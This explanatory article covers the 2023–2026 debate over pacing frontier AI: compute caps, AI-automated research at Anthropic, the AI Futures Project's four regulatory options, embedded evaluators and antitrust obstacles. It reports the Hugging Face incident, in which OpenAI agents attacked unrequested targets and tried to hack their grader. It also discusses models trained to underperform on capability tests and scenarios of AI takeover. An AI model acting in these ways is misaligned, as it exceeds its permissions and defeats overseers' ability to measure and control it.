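# Regulation as a brake on frontier AI, and the risk of a secret arms race between governments

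## What slowing frontier AI means and how the dispute arose

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building the next ones. Since 2023, researchers, company leaders and politicians have argued over whether to slow that work down. Those in favour hold that government limits, or restraint by the companies, would allow more time to make the technology safe. Opponents reply with the backfire argument, which holds that slowing down would only move the work into secret state programmes or to countries that ignore the rules.

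People who want to slow frontier AI variously favour pacing, a pause or a halt. Pacing means reducing the rate at which frontier capabilities improve while development continues. A pause stops the development of more capable models for a set time, and a halt stops it until stated conditions are met. Most industry leaders who favour restraint speak of pacing. *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, by Martin at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, attributes this to a shared fatalism, the belief that somebody will sooner or later invent any technology that can be invented. On this view, an indefinite pause is impractical, and the best hope is to slow development enough for safeguards to catch up. That belief counts against an indefinite pause but has little bearing on one lasting a year or two.

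### What drives AI progress

Developers build a frontier model in two broad stages. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict very large amounts of text. In reinforcement learning, the model then practises tasks, and the training process rewards good results. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes this as the stage that teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant. Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

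A model's capability depends on compute, data and algorithms. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, test and run models, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP). It requires chips, buildings and electricity. Data is the text, code and images a model learns from, along with the practice tasks for reinforcement learning. Algorithms are the methods, from the design of the network to the training recipe. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less compute.

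Better algorithms can therefore make up for fewer chips, which complicates attempts to slow frontier AI. Kaplan reports that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in capabilities, and that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations each. He still ranks compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. These claims are consistent because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which require chips. A cap on a company's total stock of chips would slow this research as well as training, whereas a cap on the size of a single training run would not affect the research.

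Few organisations work at this level. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, names the five largest frontier developers as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, all American-owned. Epoch AI estimated that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute and the five together probably used less than half, though their share may grow considerably within a few years. Chinese labs have less compute, and Anthropic, in a paper on competition with China, says democracies have a substantial lead. A rule that bound only these five developers would cover the strongest models but leave out perhaps half of the world's AI chips.

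### When AI does the research

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, so that progress may speed itself up. In its full form, a model would design and train its own successor without people. The labs have not reported reaching that point, but they are giving their models more and more of the work. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reported in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025.

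Favaro and Clark found that Claude did best when someone else had set the goal. Asked to speed up code that trains a small AI model, Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. Claude was weaker at judging what to try next. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone off course and had a separate copy of Claude judge whether the model or the human had proposed the better next step. The copy picked the best model's step 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it picked the models' steps only about 20% of the time.

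Some outsiders see all this as promotion. Scientific American quoted Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, who wrote that the big companies were jumping on a "hype train". Tom's Hardware objected more specifically that Anthropic had not shown how much of its recent gains came from AI-led research and how much from more compute, more data and human researchers.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has since offered a partial answer. A small METR team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. As Lorica (2026) summarises the findings in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. The team tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of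 the current acceleration. The estimated speedup is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 when one includes models from other labs. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the strongest part of the case.

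Anthropic's own threshold for "dramatic" acceleration is capabilities improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, with AI as a plausible cause. The company told investors that it might meet this threshold imminently. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra concluded from the METR report that the company had already met it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

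If the doubling is real, a six-month pause now holds back about as much progress as a year's pause would have at the old pace. Anyone who pauses alone also falls further behind rivals who carry on. Human bottlenecks still slow progress. At Anthropic, for example, Favaro and Clark say people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. If those bottlenecks disappear, Favaro and Clark expect the pace to depend on the availability of compute and the discovery of more efficient methods. Controlling chips would then be a more effective way to slow development.

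Governments might not see such a change coming. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that extreme acceleration may be hard to detect or to rule out in advance. Almost everything outsiders know about automated AI research comes from what the companies choose to disclose.

### Training, internal use and release

A company trains a new model, uses it internally, and may later release it to the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, follows the same sequence, with separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. A brake could apply at any of these stages. Limits on training would stop the company from building a more capable model. Limits on internal use would stop it from using a finished model for its research, or cap the compute the model could use for that work.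 Limits on release would keep the model from customers until it passed a test.

A rule that delays a model's public release need not slow development at all. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on a document the company published in August 2026, Mowshowitz describes an unreleased system that Anthropic called Model 2. It scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could substitute for the company's own researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic's staff could use Model 2 even though customers could not. The gap between internal and released models also distorts outside measurements of speed. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the estimated speed-up at Anthropic rises from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times when the newer internal models are included.

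Delaying a model's release by weeks could even speed up research. Developers divide their chips between research and serving users, so holding a model back leaves more chips for experiments. A delay of years would probably slow research, because developers need sales and investment to pay for their next round of hardware.

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and educator, used the distinction to criticize Anthropic in a June 2026 thread that Willison (2026) reproduced. He argued that a company that has the best model and says the world should slow down ought to make sure its own staff cannot use that model for frontier research. Howard does not want a slowdown himself and would rather open self-improvement to everybody. His test of sincerity still works for those who do want one, but outsiders need information to apply it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development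 inside frontier labs* proposes that a company publish how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee the AI agents involved, and how it divides its compute.

### From the 2023 letter to September 2026

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published the first widely signed demand to slow frontier AI. Its open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 that month. The letter called for a public and verifiable pause that included every key developer, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would check. The letter eventually drew 31,810 signatures.

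The open letter asked for less than its reputation suggests. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the letter did not seek to stop all AI research or the use of systems already on the market. Labs could have kept using their existing models internally, which mattered less in 2023, when chatbots could do little of a lab's research. No coordinated pause followed.

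The next large appeal came from employees of frontier AI companies. In a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They warned that capabilities might soon accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and said that competition kept each company and each country from slowing down alone. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, counted 1,134 signers on 28 July 2026, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reported more than 1,300 by 9 September. The statement's own page gives an undated count of 1,386.

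The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. None of them was promising to slow down. As Stan points out, the employees asked for the option to pace development later, not an immediate pause. That made the statement easier for a company to support than the 2023 letter. Ilya Sutskever, who heads Safe Superintelligence, signed but cautioned that the effort would work only if it was international and that a bad implementation could make things worse.

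Some researchers said they were also motivated by an incident that summer in which OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and safeguards. Nolan writes that they also took steps to pause training, but OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one.

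On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and he wrote on the social network X that neither company was acting responsibly. He said that OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would behave as responsibly as they would. The post had drawn 172 million views when Mok (2026) reproduced it nine days later in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*.

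Coxon's account is harder to dismiss as advertising, a charge critics often make about warnings from AI companies. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he left two months before any of his equity would have vested. Two senior colleagues who stayed backed parts of his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another team leader there, wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. These are personal judgements, and no method exists for checking Hubinger's figure. The statements carry more weight as evidence about why the labs do not stop, since the people who made them work under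 those pressures.

Coxon also went further than the July statement. According to CTech's *Gambling with our lives*, he thinks governments may at some point have to take drastic steps to stop countries from racing each other, such as forbidding developers for a time to make their models more capable.

On 12 September, four days after the resignation, Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to pace its development of frontier AI. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly endorsed it within nine hours, though Hassabis added that the details still needed work. Martin compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would accept a slower pace but none will go first without assurance that the others will not take advantage.

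David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, and other technology figures objected the same day, arguing that slowing down would let adversaries without such scruples catch up. Sacks also dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they did not, the appeal had been an attempt to capture the regulators.

### The two questions

Restraint could fail to slow frontier development in several ways. A rule might delay the release of models but not their development, cap the size of training runs while better algorithms make up the difference, or bind one company while its rivals carry on. Even if a rule slowed every American lab, its effect on the frontier would also depend on how fast developers elsewhere moved.

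The discovery of a covert government AI programme would not by itself show that restraint causes governments to race in secret. Anyone who blames restraint has to show that, without it, the government would not have started the programme, or would have kept it smaller or more open. Whether regulation slows the labs is a separate question. A weak law might barely affect them and still persuade a government to build its own models in secret, and a secret race could begin in the same year as an effective limit without being caused by it.

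## The case for limits imposed by government

A lab that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, and the public is still exposed to whatever those rivals build. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, co-founded the company hoping that a careful lab could set an example, but he now says example is not enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still believes that competitors copy safer practices when those practices attract staff and customers. He concedes that this influence is strongest for the company in the lead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) reports Amodei's conclusion that a single company that didn't follow safe practices would endanger everyone, however careful the others were.

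Anthropic's recent conduct suggests how much competition matters. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei called very substantial because only a few months usually separate the leading American labs. He also wants companies to wait before they use a much stronger model to help build its successors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that he recommends waiting 60 to 90 days but Anthropic has adopted a wait of 14, and attributes the difference to pressure from investors and the race. Amodei describes the 14-day wait as an experiment that may be lengthened, so caution about an untried rule could explain some of the gap. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies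 how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, wrote that the inadequacy of the offer nearly left him speechless.

A binding rule changes the incentives for labs. If every American lab has to wait 90 days, none of them falls behind the others by waiting. The rule also covers companies that would never have volunteered to wait.

### A cap on training compute

The simplest such rule would forbid any training run above a fixed amount of compute. An inspector would only have to count operations, not judge whether a model is dangerous. But algorithms keep improving, so models trained within the limit could become more capable over time.

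CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, reported that the training compute of the largest models was doubling about every seven months, or growing about 3.3-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year. The two gains multiply, so "effective compute", meaning compute adjusted for better methods, has grown roughly 20-fold a year. A cap on the size of training runs would stop the growth in training compute, but effective compute would still grow about sixfold a year from better algorithms.

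The cap reduces growth in effective compute from 20-fold to sixfold. If multiplying effective compute by a given factor always adds about the same amount of capability, growth should be compared on a logarithmic scale. The cap then removes ln 3.3 ÷ (ln 3.3 + ln 6), or about 40%, of the growth, and progress that used to take 12 months would take 20. The result depends on both growth rates, and the last two rows below use slower ones.

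| Yearly growth in training compute before the cap | Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Share of past growth removed | Time needed for a year's former progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold | 6-fold | 40% | 20 months |
| 4-fold | 6-fold | 44% | 21 months |
| 3.3-fold | 3-fold | 52% | 25 months |
| 2-fold | 6-fold | 28% | 17 months |

To stop capability from growing, rather than only slow its growth, a regulator would have to cut the cap to a sixth of its previous level every year. A limit of 10^26 operations would fall to about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. By then the rule would cover many more developers, most of them far from the frontier.

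The cap's starting level is also a problem. Given the training figures Kaplan published, a cap at 10^26 operations would not have restricted most of Anthropic's 2026 releases, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan also said that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high. If those estimates also exaggerated how fast training compute was growing, the last row of the table is more accurate than the first.

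In *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong, backslashN (2026) pointed out that the figure includes reinforcement learning and called it bad news for any agreement that relies on monitoring large computing clusters. Such agreements assume that nobody can build a dangerous model on the smaller clusters they leave out. Another user replied that Kaplan's statement covers "most" models, so the strongest, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more. A cap at 10^26 might therefore still affect the few models that matter most, at least for a year or so.

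Defenders of compute limits can reasonably reply that a rule could also limit compute for the experiments that produce better algorithms. Suppose such a rule halved the rate of algorithmic progress, so that efficiency rose sixfold every two years, or about 2.4-fold a year. Together with the cap on training runs, it would remove about 70% of past growth instead of 40%. The halving is only an illustration, and the case for limiting research compute depends heavily on how much such a rule would actually slow algorithmic progress.

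Automated research, however, could make a fixed cap less effective. If AI systems doubled the rate of algorithmic progress, efficiency would rise 36-fold a year, and capability under the cap would grow faster than it used to without one. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace, which makes this more than a theoretical worry, though METR measured performance on tasks, not algorithmic efficiency. A government that wants to slow frontier AI probably has to limit the research as well as the final training run.

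### Four options for limiting the research

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice, which lets opponents attack plans that its supporters do not hold. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, had tried to fill this gap in August 2026 with *How to pace the US frontier*. In it, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) set out four options for American regulation, after what they say was most of a week's work. They would prefer an international agreement but think domestic rules could come first.

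The crudest option is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those a company keeps for internal use. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their compute to run finished models for outside customers. Auditors would then only have to check whether any compute was used for something else. Lifland and colleagues see the pause as a stopgap until rules that allow training are ready. When the pause ended, companies would still have their chips, plus any they had added during it, so progress could jump. They worry about this more for long international agreements than for a short American pause.

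A less drastic rule would require AI companies to devote minimum shares of their compute to certain uses. In the project's example, a company would devote at least 70% to outside customers and 25% to safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Outside auditors with extensive access to the company would check the split. The company would also have to publish the code and results of everything it ran on the safety share, with limited exceptions. If it used this share to improve its models, it would be paying for research that its competitors could use, so the auditors would not have to decide whether each experiment counted as safety work.

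Publication might discourage researchers from testing safety methods on the company's best models, since the results would expose how those models work. Lifland and colleagues would start with a safety share of about 5%, let auditors approve redactions, and raise the share once the system was producing safety research without much improvement in capabilities. Even then, they assume that safety work would advance capabilities by as much as another 5% of compute spent on capabilities would. The government would also measure the models' capabilities directly and adjust the shares. A company might train its models to do badly on those tests, but the project thinks auditors could catch this by training the models further on the same tasks and reviewing the company's research records.

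In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026), two of the project's writers, have since examined how well auditors could check the split. They propose that companies log each workload's purpose and the chips it used. They conclude that companies trying to cheat could defeat this basic method, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. An error of that size would be tolerable in their example, where a slowdown cuts capabilities research from 66% to 20% of compute. If the 6% refers to a company's total compute, however, it exceeds the 5% that the August proposal leaves for such research. Auditors could then miss enough hidden work to double that research, so a limit this strict would need a more accurate audit.

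Another option is to restrict which models companies may use to automate their research, without limiting compute. The project's best guess is that companies should wait at least nine months after a model finishes training before using it this way. Amodei's 60 to 90 days and Anthropic's 14 days are shorter versions of the same rule. The rule would have a large effect only if each model greatly sped up work on the next, so people who doubt that recursive self-improvement is near would give up little by accepting it. The public would also probably get new models before the labs could use them for research, whereas labs now use them first.

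To enforce the age limit, auditors would have to examine a model's work and decide whether it was helping with AI research. Exceptions for safety research and testing would be useful, but companies could disguise other work as either. The rule also only delays the use of each model to develop the next. A lab could use a model for AI research from its tenth month, and by then the lab might have stronger models waiting. The project's modelling suggests that, compared with minimum compute shares, an age limit would allow faster progress at lower capability levels and slower progress at higher ones. This would be an advantage if most of the danger lies late in the process.

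The last option, which the project considers ideal if done well, is to limit risk itself. Several outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate the chance that a company's operations over the coming period would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The government would take a weighted average of these estimates and require the company to keep it below a maximum. A company could then go faster when it had good evidence of safety, and would have a reason to choose a safer design even if it was less efficient.

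Lifland and colleagues illustrate this with a risk limit of roughly 1% a month. They suppose that, at full speed, AI would take 18 months to go from fully automating coding to beating top experts at virtually all mental work, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Their regime might lower that chance to about 40%. The monthly limit is consistent with that figure if there are three companies with independent risks, since 54 company-months at 1% each give a total risk of about 42%. But the regime is meant to lengthen the process, and over 30 months the same limit would permit a total risk of about 60%, so the government would have to tighten it as the slowdown lengthened.

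The numbers are extraordinary by the standards of other industries. Lifland and colleagues themselves compare them with the US aviation regulator's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. The estimates would also rest on judgement. METR's existing risk reports contain no numerical estimates of this kind, companies would press assessors to find their models safe, and a government could use the process to punish a company it disliked. A fixed compute share leaves less room for such abuse. IFP, a US think tank, proposes combining the two approaches by having companies move compute towards customers or safety research only after automated research crossed a risk threshold worked out in advance.

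The project says Washington could require pacing today with little preparation, though it accepts that some of its options may need Congress. A reader of the AI Futures Project blog commented that no statute explicitly mentions compute allocation, frontier training runs or capability caps, so the president would have to rely on general laws such as the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The Supreme Court has already ruled 6–3 that this act does not authorise peacetime tariffs. Some of the project's members think aggressive pacing would clearly help now, while others expect its effect to be neutral or slightly good until AI is close to automating all coding, which their median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. They all favour trying out a moderate version immediately.

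### Whether slowing American labs slows China

These rules would bind only companies under American jurisdiction. Lifland and colleagues argue that the rules would still slow Chinese developers, because those developers learn from American ones. Some of this learning happens through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The rest happens through theft of research methods or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). If American labs have weaker models and fewer new algorithms, Chinese developers have less to copy.

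Copying certainly happens. *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, from the advocacy group America First Policy Institute, lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI among the developers that have reported distillation. Andrew Lohn (2026) told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission that China may want model weights, algorithms, chips and the unwritten knowledge used in training. Neither account measures how much of China's progress depends on these methods.

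The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads by four to eight months and that China would need about a year to catch up if American labs stopped completely. At their present speed, Chinese labs would close the gap in four to eight months, so the estimate implies that they would slow to roughly one third to two thirds of that speed without new American work to copy. A full American halt would therefore hold China back considerably without stopping it, and a partial slowdown would have a smaller effect.

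Others believe the dependence is greater. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy in which smuggled chips and stolen technology keep the gap at one to two years instead of four to five. Kyle Chan's written testimony for a House committee, by contrast, describes Chinese labs working hard on efficiency because export controls and scarce capital leave them short of compute. Labs that have learned to get more from fewer chips would not stop advancing just because American labs did. None of these figures is a direct measurement, and the one-year estimate could easily be wrong by several months in either direction.

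The argument also changes if American labs stop China from copying their work. Slowing down at home would then no longer slow China, but Chinese labs would already be moving more slowly, which would give the United States more time. The argument is most persuasive when a slowdown is combined with better security. American labs are not yet secure against a determined state, so if a company races to superhuman AI, China may steal it soon afterwards. Lifland and colleagues think that slowing capabilities while rushing to improve security could leave the United States with a larger lead when it matters most.

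Some ways of slowing AI development could help rivals copy models or give them more reason to steal them. Lohn notes that China cannot try out an unreleased model such as Mythos and would have to steal it to learn what it can do. Holding models back therefore prevents distillation, which means training another model on their answers, but gives spies more reason to break in. A rule that sent 70% of compute to outside customers could make distillation easier and theft less tempting, since companies would sell more of their models' answers.

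According to the project, the United States could speed up again before it lost the lead if China did not slow down. Domestic pacing could therefore gain perhaps a year, but only if Washington notices in time that China is catching up.

### What Amodei and Anthropic have asked Congress for

Amodei's November essay proposes five principles for legislation, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier (Parekh 2026, *AI*). First, a company would have to assess the risks each time it began training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents. Second, a government agency or licensed private testers would examine frontier models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the government could block internal training as well as release. Third, companies would have to admit outside assessors, called embedded evaluators,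 and give them access like an employee's.

The remaining two principles deal with speed. One would prevent full recursive self-improvement, possibly through the 60- to 90-day wait. The other would stop a company from training or deploying models beyond set capability thresholds unless its safety and security had improved to match. They resemble milder versions of the AI Futures Project's age limit on research models and its limit on risk. Amodei rejects a pause or a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He would combine the domestic rules with tighter controls on chips, a ban on China's remote use of data centres, and action against distillation.

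He also wants federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. Compliance would not protect a company from lawsuits over harm caused by its carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with both positions but considers even the standards Anthropic holds up as an example far too low.

The bill Anthropic had been circulating in Congress was much weaker. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October 2026, six weeks before the essay. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack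 or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Labs could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. BagheeraAltered's *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (2026) adds that a federal judge, not an agency, would have the power to halt a model, and that the bill would override some state laws on disclosure and incident reporting.

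Anthropic's draft bill made safety advocates furious. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the main bill before Congress, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. He argued that the draft might make it legally harder than it is now to keep a dangerous model off the market, and that passing it could forestall stronger regulation later. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic promised to rewrite part of the bill.

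Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put proposals the company had made in June into legal language, and that the ideas in Amodei's first essay on pacing were too new for that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, was not persuaded, because Congress takes a draft bill as a statement of what a company wants. Cimino's account fits most of the draft. But in June Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, had named four dangers that should allow the government to block a model. The draft reportedly includes only the first three as grounds for blocking and omits the fourth, automated research that could accelerate the others.

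That omission matters to anyone who hopes to slow development. The draft covered the release and use of finished models. Its test of imminent harm would be hard to apply to a training run, since nobody can show that an unfinished model is about to cause harm. The draft could have kept a dangerous product from customers without slowing the research behind it.

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and say AI will be a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass, and that it is possible but unlikely that enough Republicans would vote to override a veto.

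## The case for labs slowing down together

AI companies could also agree to slow down together, without waiting for Congress. Amodei is the best-known advocate of this approach, though he thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense.

### What the extra time would be for

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the labs could have done little with a pause in 2023, because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He compares looking for their alignment problems to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways that researchers can study. He thinks that if companies gained an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, and spent it on alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. The public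 would also have longer to decide how society should use the technology.

Two developments persuaded Amodei that this had become urgent. Since about the summer of 2026, AI had been speeding up its own development. Then, in the Hugging Face break-in, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is his own forecast, and no test supports the dates. The incident better supports his more modest claim that researchers now have real misbehaviour to learn from.

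Amodei is less convincing about 2023. That year's open letter proposed using a pause to write shared safety protocols and have outsiders audit them, and none of that work required a deceptive model. He now wants outside assessors in every frontier lab, and they would know their job better if the labs had admitted them three years ago.

Others doubt that a year or two would be enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The disagreement is about how hard alignment is, which nobody knows how to measure. The answer affects how many countries would have to take part. If China could catch up in about a year, as the AI Futures Project estimates, American companies could not gain many years by themselves.

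Amodei's plan for pacing has three steps:

1. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators on a lasting basis. Anthropic committed to this immediately and asked governments to require it of the others.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government support, because some of this coordination is legally risky.
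3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

Companies and governments need not take the steps strictly in order. The first step would not slow anything by itself, but rivals have little reason to trust a promise to slow down that they cannot check.

### Evaluators inside the labs

If a lab promises to wait 14 days before it uses a new model for research, competitors cannot tell whether it keeps the promise, because both the training and the research happen inside the company. Under Amodei's proposal, evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). They could then check when training ended and which model ran which job. An organisation with teams in several labs could also tell each lab that the others were keeping their promises, without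 revealing trade secrets.

Amodei cites the precedent of banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors alongside a bank's own staff. Karpf (2026) replies in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that those supervisors are there only because the government requires it, and that their influence comes from the threat of heavy fines. A lab that invites evaluators voluntarily can also dismiss them.

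Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. He says Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. If evaluators earned a fifth of that, he argues, they would eventually apply to work for the company they were assessing. Matching the salary would make them dependent on funders with a stake in the company's success. He expects something like the relationship between Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

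The Enron example is also a warning about relying on legislation. The law required Enron, as a listed company, to have its accounts audited, but Enron chose and paid its auditor. A law that required labs to be evaluated but let them choose and pay their evaluators would have the same flaw.

METR, which Amodei names as a possible evaluator, had an early trial of this kind of access in its October assessment of Anthropic, though the company's redactions limited what the team could publish. Karpf quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who says METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. Embedded evaluators, who can report a broken promise but cannot make Anthropic keep it, had begun work at the company by the end of November, according to Amodei.

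### Why an agreement might be illegal

Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would admit them too, ABC News reports. He welcomed a federal framework of safety standards but said OpenAI did not need to wait for one. Musk and Hassabis had also endorsed the essay. Whether anything slows down depends on details that all three left open, namely how much labs would slow down, when they would start, and what would happen to a company that didn't comply.

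Labs that agree to slow down together could break the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers brought a class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that they allege an agreement to slow the improvement of competing products and want an injunction and triple damages. The harm would fall on paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

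The plaintiffs built their case almost entirely from public statements. Amodei had written that companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. Two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption, and the day after that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that the companies knowingly took a legal risk, but have no internal documents and would still have to show that a series of essays and posts amounted to an agreement.

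The plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, and may not need to. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court refused to let an engineers' society defend its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that competition would endanger public safety. If courts applied the same reasoning here, sincere fear of AI would be a weak defence.

Congress could remove the obstacle, but the administration opposes that. AI companies have asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration calls the request "moat-digging," meaning that the companies want protection from competitors.

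Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, had already given a similar answer. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told the two companies to go ahead and slow down, but rejected both any suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and any approval process that would replace product liability. In his view, liability and market pressure already discipline the companies.

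His answer leaves each company legally free to slow down on its own, but a company that does so loses ground to the rest. The companies could avoid this by agreeing on a common pace, but such an agreement exposes them to lawsuits.

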